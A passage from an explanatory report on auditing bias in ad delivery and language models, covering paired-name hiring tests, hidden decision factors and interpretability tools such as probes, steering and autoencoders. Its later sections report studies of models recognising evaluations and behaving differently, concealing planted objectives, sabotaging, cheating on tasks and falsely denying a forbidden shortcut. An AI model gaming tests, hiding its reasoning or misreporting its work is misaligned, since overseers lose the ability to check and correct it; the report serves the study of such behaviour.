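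Neither the VRS nor a split budget stops the platform from sorting people within each group. In a campaign for women only, the click predictor still determines which women see the ad, and it may pass over those with little money or an unusual work history. Both repairs also need a list of groups, so neither would protect an unlisted group, such as people who tend to click on scams.

### After the court's oversight

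The court's oversight of the VRS was due to end on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. The U.S. Department of Justice lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, with an update that December. The executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, so the government is less likely to press Meta to continue.

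Advertisers apparently still have to declare housing, job and financial ads, even though the deadline has passed. Meta widened the credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services in general, according to a Meta developer page. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's page on these special categories between June 28 and August 1, 2026, and a later record shows the page was still up on September 5. But the declaration also triggers limits on targeting, so Meta could keep requiring it and switch off the VRS without advertisers noticing.

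An outsider could check whether Meta has kept the correction in place by repeating the 2025 test, which ran the hair product ad once undeclared and once declared as housing. In that test, the Black share of the audience was about 20 percentage points lower for the declared ad. If the two audiences now look alike, Meta has probably weakened the correction or turned it off. Each pair of ads would cost about $40.

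## Using the same outside tests on language models

Language models are easier to test than ad systems. A test ad costs about $20 to run for a day, and the platform reports only a few traits of the people who saw it. With a language model, a researcher can send thousands of requests, change any detail about the person described and read every answer. Companies use these models to screen job applications, and people ask them for advice on pay and health. A model that has learned to treat some people differently could therefore affect who gets an interview, much as an ad system affects who sees the job ad.

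The parts of an ad audit correspond roughly to these parts of a language model audit:

| Ad audit | Language model audit |
|---|---|
| Two ads that differ in one feature | Two prompts that differ in one detail, such as an applicant's name |
| The same budget, target audience and starting time | The same instructions, question format and position in a list |
| The platform's report on who saw each ad | The model's answers |
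| Voter records, which show viewers' race | People's ratings, which show what a difference between answers means |
| A picture too faint for people to see | A writing style or college that hints at a trait without naming it |

Ad auditors needed voter records because they couldn't see the race of the people their ads reached. Someone testing a language model writes the person's race or gender into the prompt, so the difficulty is in measuring the outcome. Yes-or-no decisions can be compared directly, but someone has to judge whether two pieces of career advice differ in a way that matters, and the model under test shouldn't be the judge.

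The faint picture has no exact counterpart for language models, because a person can read every word the model receives. The nearest equivalent is a cue that a person checking for bias would probably overlook.

### Names and dialects

Hofmann and colleagues used dialect as such a cue in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning. The models openly expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans but made highly negative associations when only dialect suggested a writer's race, as Lukk (2026) recounts in *FairFund-Bench*. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but it showed that asking a model directly about a group can miss how it treats people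 from that group.

Most audits use names instead, following experiments in which researchers sent invented résumés to human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as the employer. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level vacancies. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

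A pair in which both applicants get the same answer reveals no preference. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, the test calculates:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the names made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² was about 186. The gap in interview rates was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

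None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias was reversed by the training that companies use to make models behave acceptably. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from before 2024, so it is weak evidence for a trend across the industry.

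### Adding the details of a real job

Those prompts contained little about the job beyond the employer, title and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of adding more detail. They used real résumés, varied the names and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points for all four models with public weights.

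The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering. It came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although for this test they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with an older Claude model. Removing the praise of diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

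Test ads ran on the live platform, so they tested the system as deployed. An auditor of a language model often has to guess the instructions an employer gives it, and these results suggest that whether the model passes can depend on that guess.

Karvonen and Marks also took anonymised résumés and added one line saying the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models with public weights favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges, so deleting names has the same weakness as deleting gender from Facebook's similarity tool. But a college may also suggest prestige or region. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible came from altering the models' internal activity, which an outside test can't do.

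### When the question changes the result

Name-based audits often disagree. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the least favourable advice and another in which white women's names did best. Lukk argued that question format explains much of the disagreement.

Lukk gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical costs or education. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one request at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Lukk also asked them to divide $10,000 among several people. The racial gap was $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also told different stories, which Lukk balanced across the races.

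The models may have split the money evenly in the first kind of prompt because they recognised a test for bias, or simply because an even split is the obvious answer to identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to separate these explanations using applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. The five models they tested always ranked otherwise identical applicants equally, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants differed only in a trivial detail such as a hobby. The experiment couldn't settle the question because the models described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests just as often as the race comparisons, 89% of the time, so they may have taken special care in both.

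Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests and planned 36 comparisons between groups. None of the 36 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal that Lukk had found did not appear. Being first in the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although the estimates were too imprecise to establish which effect was larger. Auditors therefore need to control for list position as carefully as they control for price in an ad auction. An auditor who always put white applicants first could mistake the advantage of being first for a racial preference.

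### Advice instead of decisions

Language models give advice in paragraphs, which are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) used 6,000 open-ended requests for help in negotiating a job offer, identical except for the person's gender, age and occupation. The researchers extracted 139,151 suggestions from the answers and grouped them by subject. Women received 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support, and men received 89% of those about working with clients.

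A second experiment used 80,000 requests and four models, with gender indicated only by names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for, such as parental leave and company shares. The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to recommend it to women (the correlation between caregiving association and priority for men was −0.71).

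Three of these models also appeared in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women about equally. All three still told women to ask for less money than men, so a model that passes a test of hiring decisions can still give unequal advice.

The relevance objection applies here too, since more women than men may want flexible hours. But the requests said nothing about children or preferences, so a woman who cared mostly about money would have received advice based on assumptions about women. Born and colleagues did not follow anyone who used the advice, so its effect on pay is unknown.

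Differences in open-ended text can also affect later decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the applicants' names and produced nearly a million résumé summaries. Subtle differences in how the summaries described applicants made models' later hiring judgements less stable. An auditor who tested only the final decision, using a fixed summary, would miss this effect.

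### Factors missing from the stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but auditors still need paired tests because that reasoning can omit factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never cited either trait as a factor.

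Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that language models produced fluent but fabricated explanations. Researchers have since often tested this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. Reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time in one study cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Even a model that mentions an influence in its reasoning may omit it from the answer that users see. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, one of the more consistent models, mentioned the influence in its reasoning in 95.5% of cases but in its answers in only 72.5%.

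Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned these omissions into a method of searching for factors that nobody has thought to test. They applied it to seven models making decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each group.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might affect the outcome. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to an application and removing it.
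3. Another model follows the instructions to make pairs of applications, and a third discards factors whose pairs differ in other ways too. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The model under test decides on both versions. McNemar's test then shows whether the factor changed decisions more often in one direction than the other.
5. A further model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of those cases cite the factor as a reason, the procedure drops it, because a person reading the reasoning could have found it.

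Testing starts with a few applications per group and adds more in stages. The procedure stops early for factors with very strong evidence and abandons those unlikely to reach significance.

### Testing a hundred candidates

A search like this needs a strict standard of evidence. If an auditor tests 100 factors on 1,500 loan applications each, about five would appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if none did.

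Arcuschin and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction), as Ali and colleagues had done with their job ads. Each of the 100 factors must then reach a threshold of 0.0005, which means a χ² above about 12.1. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. In this invented example, two factors each change the decision on 90 applications:

| Factor | Approved only with it | Approved only without it | χ² | Probability by chance |
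|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal writing | 70 | 20 | 26.7 | 0.0000002 |
| Membership of a sports club | 61 | 29 | 10.7 | 0.0011 |

Formal writing passes the test easily and raises the approval rate by (70 − 20) ÷ 1,500, or 3.3 percentage points. Club membership raises the rate by 2.1 points but fails the test. If the auditor had tested only 30 factors, the threshold would have been 0.0017 and club membership would have passed. A broader search covers more possibilities but may miss weaker effects. One remedy is to retest the ten most promising factors on new applications, where the threshold would be 0.005.

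### What the search found

The real search tested between 30 and 190 factors per model. It found the preferences for women and minority applicants that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as some that few auditors would have thought to test. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when applicants wrote formally. In one case, it rejected a casually worded request for a holiday loan, citing the holiday as a "significant red flag", but approved a formal version of the same request. Its reasoning mentioned writing style in only 2.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

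In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud and rejected the loan when the application described him as Caucasian. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular factors. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It was less reliable at producing the same list each time. In five runs on one model, it found a gender preference every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

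The method partly solves the problem of not knowing what to look for. It can find a factor that no auditor had listed, but only if a language model can describe the factor and edit it into an application. It would probably miss a latent category that has no ordinary description. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate, so a person still has to judge each result.

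### Agents and tests they can recognise

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. An auditor can still change one detail at the start, but each action affects the model's later inputs, so two runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to that detail. The auditor therefore has to run each version many times and compare long records of activity.

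A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Studies of ad delivery did not have this problem, because their test ads were real ads shown to real people. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers at the MATS programme and Apollo Research gave models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real conversations in 2025, and the leading models were surprisingly good at telling them apart. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in this ability within a few months.

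*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to make its tests more realistic. The researchers recorded coworkers' ordinary use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran similar tasks in a simulation. Models that compared the two sets of records could barely tell which came from a test, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were better at recognizing tests in the scenarios the researchers most wanted to study, in which an agent had a chance to sabotage safety research. In those scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test 36.3% of the time when it reasoned first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so 17.1% of the time.

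A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that the later Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In its system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that readings of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how much recognition changed those choices, or in which direction.

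A paired prompt can measure that effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The experiment was small and used one task, but the difference between the two versions is large. The effect may depend heavily on the model, which may help explain why other researchers, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

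### How much a clean result is worth

Vohra and Ravikiran give good reason to trust a test that finds nothing, because they measured which differences it could detect. They planted artificial differences in some rankings and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not the smallest. After adding more data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places in the hiring rankings. They could not rule out a penalty of the size Lukk had reported for loans or emergency care. Finding no penalty above a stated size is useful to applicants, because they are affected by the model's decisions, not by associations it has learned but doesn't act on.

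Sceptics can point to Karvonen and Marks's models, which passed a simple test and failed a realistic one. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals people intend). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

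Each view is reasonable for a different kind of test. An employer could take real applications, change only the names and send them one at a time through its usual screening system. Little in any single prompt would then reveal the test, so finding no difference in how the system treated the applications would be strong evidence about the factors the employer varied. A rare, dramatic situation is harder to disguise. Souly and colleagues note that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it faces a high-stakes task that companies don't yet give to models. They found no confirmed sabotage but warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

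## Looking for unintended concepts inside a model

Behavioural tests can miss a category that a model has learned, either because the model rarely acts on it or because no auditor has thought of it. A white-box audit can search for the category in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input, but finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it.

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a system uses a proxy for a trait if some quantity inside the system is strongly associated with the trait and changing that quantity changes the output.

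### Association and influence

A shop's software uses pregnancy to choose ads only if something in the software is both associated with pregnancy and influences which ads it chooses. For example, the software might estimate which customers are pregnant from purchases such as prenatal vitamins. If it stores that estimate but chooses ads at random, the estimate has no influence on the ads. If it instead chooses ads by whether a customer has a loyalty card, and having a card is unrelated to pregnancy, it still isn't using pregnancy.

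Datta and colleagues also describe a shop that disguises its use of pregnancy. In a version with invented numbers, the shop has 100 pregnant customers and 100 others, and half of each group look at ads. It sends baby ads to the 50 pregnant customers who look at ads and the 50 other customers who don't. Half the recipients are pregnant, as are half the customers, so an audit of who received the ads would find no skew. Yet reversing the software's estimate of whether any given customer is pregnant would reverse its decision about sending that customer the ads. Only someone who can see and change the software's internal quantities could easily discover this.

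The researchers measure association on a scale from 0 to 1:

Association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X,Z)

X is the internal quantity and Z is the trait. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure counts uncertainty in both directions because a large enough set of inputs will predict almost any trait. A full purchase history may predict pregnancy, but the history as a whole gets a low score because pregnancy doesn't predict it.

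Influence is the probability that the output changes when a randomly chosen person's value replaces the real one. In the disguised shop, it is 50% because half of the replacements reverse the pregnancy estimate.

An auditor sets a minimum for each measure, and weak proxies can fall below it. If 80% of men and 20% of women have a particular interest, that interest's association with gender is only 0.16. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) acknowledges that many proxies with little individual influence can have a large combined influence, and that finding them would require searching through combinations. The ten interests that almost restored the haulage firm's skew are an example of such a combination.

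The method also requires the auditor to name the trait in advance and have data on who has it. A person then has to judge whether each use of information associated with the trait is acceptable. A lender, for instance, has a good reason to consider income, even though it may be associated with health.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations are associated with a trait, such as the writer's gender. An auditor runs texts by men and women through the model, records the activations, and fits a weight for each number in them so that the weighted sum predicts the writer's gender. If the sum also predicts gender on held-out texts, the activations contain information about gender. Like the method of Datta and colleagues, a probe can find only a trait that somebody has already named.

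Testing for influence means changing the activations. The probe's weights define a direction, and an auditor can remove whatever part of an activation lies along it (ablation) or add more of it (steering). If h is the activation, d is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and s is the strength of the steering:

Ablation: h − (h · d) × d

Steering: h + s × d

Suppose that an activation has two numbers, (4, 2), and that d is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of d in the activation is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Ablation subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which contains none of d. Steering with a strength of 2 adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation and gives (5.2, 3.6). If such a change alters the model's decisions more than an equally large change in a random direction does, d influences those decisions. Karvonen and Marks altered activations in their hiring tests for a similar purpose.

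A sparse autoencoder can suggest directions without anyone first guessing which concept to look for. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions that correspond to the nonzero numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few directions, so each direction, called a feature, tends to correspond to something that recurs in the data. Nobody chooses the features, and they have no names at first. The usual way to name one, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is for a person or another model to read the inputs on which the feature is most active and note what they have in common. An autoencoder can therefore reveal a concept that nobody suspected, if someone recognises it.

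### A planted objective

To test whether these tools work, researchers need a model with a hidden concept they already know. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5.

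Developers often train a language model using a reward model that scores its answers. The researchers trained Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. An auditor would see dozens of odd, seemingly unrelated habits and would have to discover that they were all attempts to please a reward model.

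*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original study found the objective. AI agents have since attempted the same task. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and a search engine for the training data were important. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

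Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the target model's data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by giving the agents another way to search for the documents. In the researchers' own tests, an autoencoder trained on general text had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This dependence on training data is a serious weakness for finding unintended categories, because the target model's data may contain no documents that reveal them.

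### A harmful persona that nobody specified

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a harmful concept that nobody had specified, whereas Marks and colleagues' objective had been written out in full before training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on small sets of examples. Each set contained 6,000 questions from one field, such as health or car maintenance, with wrong answers.

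The fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers about other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features.
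2. They put 44 questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced harmful answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering the fine-tuned models the opposite way made them less harmful.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active, and named it.

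The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". They propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so making the toxic persona more active reduces the training error, much as a harmful grouping reduces a click predictor's error. It also makes the model more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects, such as suggesting bank robbery.

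If harmful behaviour is the trait, the toxic persona meets both conditions for proxy use. Its activity separated the harmful models from the harmless ones in every field the researchers examined, and steering it changed the models' answers. It is the closest case here to a harmful abstraction that no one specified. The researchers chose to train on bad advice, but they did not specify harmful behaviour in general.

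The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the 44 questions. Harmful answers appeared once bad examples reached 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. Below those levels, an auditor who checked only the answers would have passed models that were already changing.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature caused a normal model to give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the category came from ordinary human writing, but it doesn't prove that these documents caused it.

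Wang and colleagues point out that their search was relatively easy because they already knew about the harmful behaviour, could trigger it with a fixed set of questions, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. To see how much this had helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. A reviewer who read those 100 labels might well have become suspicious without seeing a harmful answer. But proving that the features caused harmful answers still required questions that elicited them.

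### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in English instead of as a list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluation, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

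These descriptions helped explain an unplanned category of people during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced an answer in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

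The model guessed which English speakers were "really" Russian, though nobody had told it to. This is better evidence about the categories models learn on their own than any planted objective, but the audit began only because someone noticed answers in the wrong language. If the model had instead given those users slightly worse advice in English, the audit might never have happened.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a model's activations can also contain categories that the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, to identify the native language of the writers of English essays, the age group of bloggers, and the period of old books. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a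 much more capable model, did far better from the text alone. At least for models like Qwen, examining the activations is a better way to find out whether the model can tell two groups of people apart than asking it.

Anthropic has used these tools in several release assessments. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, and added a line saying that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although its written output never mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8's activations also referred to a grader when neither the prompt nor the answer did.

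### Can the descriptions be trusted?

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still contain false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the rebuilding test doesn't penalise a false addition if the rebuilt activation comes out the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more reliable.

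*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar tool, in which the descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without revealing much about it.

The tool might also be reconstructing the text the model is reading and describing that instead. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this objection with models trained to hint at a secret word without using it. Three such models received the same text, and the tool produced three different descriptions, so the differences must have come from the models.

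Researchers can edit a description of a model's activations to test how it relates to the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included an instruction that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This toy experiment connected a description to the model's behaviour, but the result depended on small details of the prompt.

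Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by briefly rewarding accurate statements near the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks, even while its reconstructions kept improving.

### How often audits succeed

On the planted objective, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. But the researchers read activations from the part of the model where a previous study had located the concept, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which part to read. When the researchers read a later part, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but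 not the reward model.

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of the models on example conversations and others on invented documents about the behaviour, then trained all of them not to reveal it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

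| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a program that gives the model many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool was black-box. White-box tools helped most with models that had been trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

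One planted behaviour depended on a category of people. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find this, but a program that made the models write the user's side of the conversation did. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the models treated staff from different companies. With this program, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, without needing a list of groups in advance. The program probably worked because the fine-tuning had included many such users, so it might not reveal a category that a model had learned gradually from millions of ordinary texts.

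Sparse autoencoders helped expose a hidden bias against regulating AI, raising the number of successful runs on one model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With activation oracles, 14 in 16 succeeded. These oracles are models that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They are flexible, but the question can suggest the answer, so they provide weaker evidence of a concept that nobody suspected.

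The investigator caused some of the failures. In models that faked success on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence, so the benchmark probably understates what white-box tools can do. Looking only at AuditBench could also lead readers to underrate these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

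Developers can test their release audits in the same way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. With help from an automated agent that tested the models' behaviour, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but the summaries of thousands of conversations left them out. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that hid its behaviour.

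### Natural behaviours, misleading labels and false alarms

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural category may be spread across much more of it. Anthropic has tested its tools on behaviours that weren't planted by having agents predict how a model's behaviour would change when someone edited the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

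That result is a serious problem for claims about influence, because the second condition requires predicting the effect of a change. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, descriptions can suggest what a model has represented, but an auditor will still have to change something to learn whether it influences the model's behaviour. Planted behaviours are useful because researchers need to know the right answer to calculate a success rate. AuditBench varies how the behaviours are planted, which at least shows how much the rate depends on the planting method.

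Feature labels can mislead too. The ten features that most strongly controlled harmful answers in GPT-4o included "understatement" and "misc. fiction/narration", which a reviewer searching 2.1 million labels for alarming words would have passed over. Even the name "toxic persona" is only a rough guide to what that feature does. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature named for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Steering is therefore a useful check on a label, because it shows what the feature does as well as where it is active.

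Another difficulty is that when a model has many features, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an audit tool checks a million harmless features and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 features. If the model also has ten harmful features and the tool flags them all, fewer than one in a hundred flagged features is harmful.

A second test, steering, can remove most of the false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless features, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, the 1,000 false alarms fall to ten. Wang and colleagues narrowed their search similarly, and software can do nearly all of the work. But they could score the steered answers only because they knew what a harmful answer looked like, so a harm that nobody has thought of can't be scored this way.

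Comparing a model with an earlier version also narrows the search to features that have changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) could recover the purpose of fine-tuning this way before the fine-tuned model had generated any text. On emergent misalignment, their method beat a black-box comparison but not the best existing methods for comparing models. These comparisons don't help find a category that was already in the earlier version.

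### Applying the tools to ads

Datta and colleagues came closest to testing an ad system. They simulated contraception and credit advertising with real datasets and found proxies in the resulting models. The models were fairly simple ones, such as decision trees, in which software can check each part of the calculation. The other experiments in this section used language models, so their success rates may not carry over to ad delivery.

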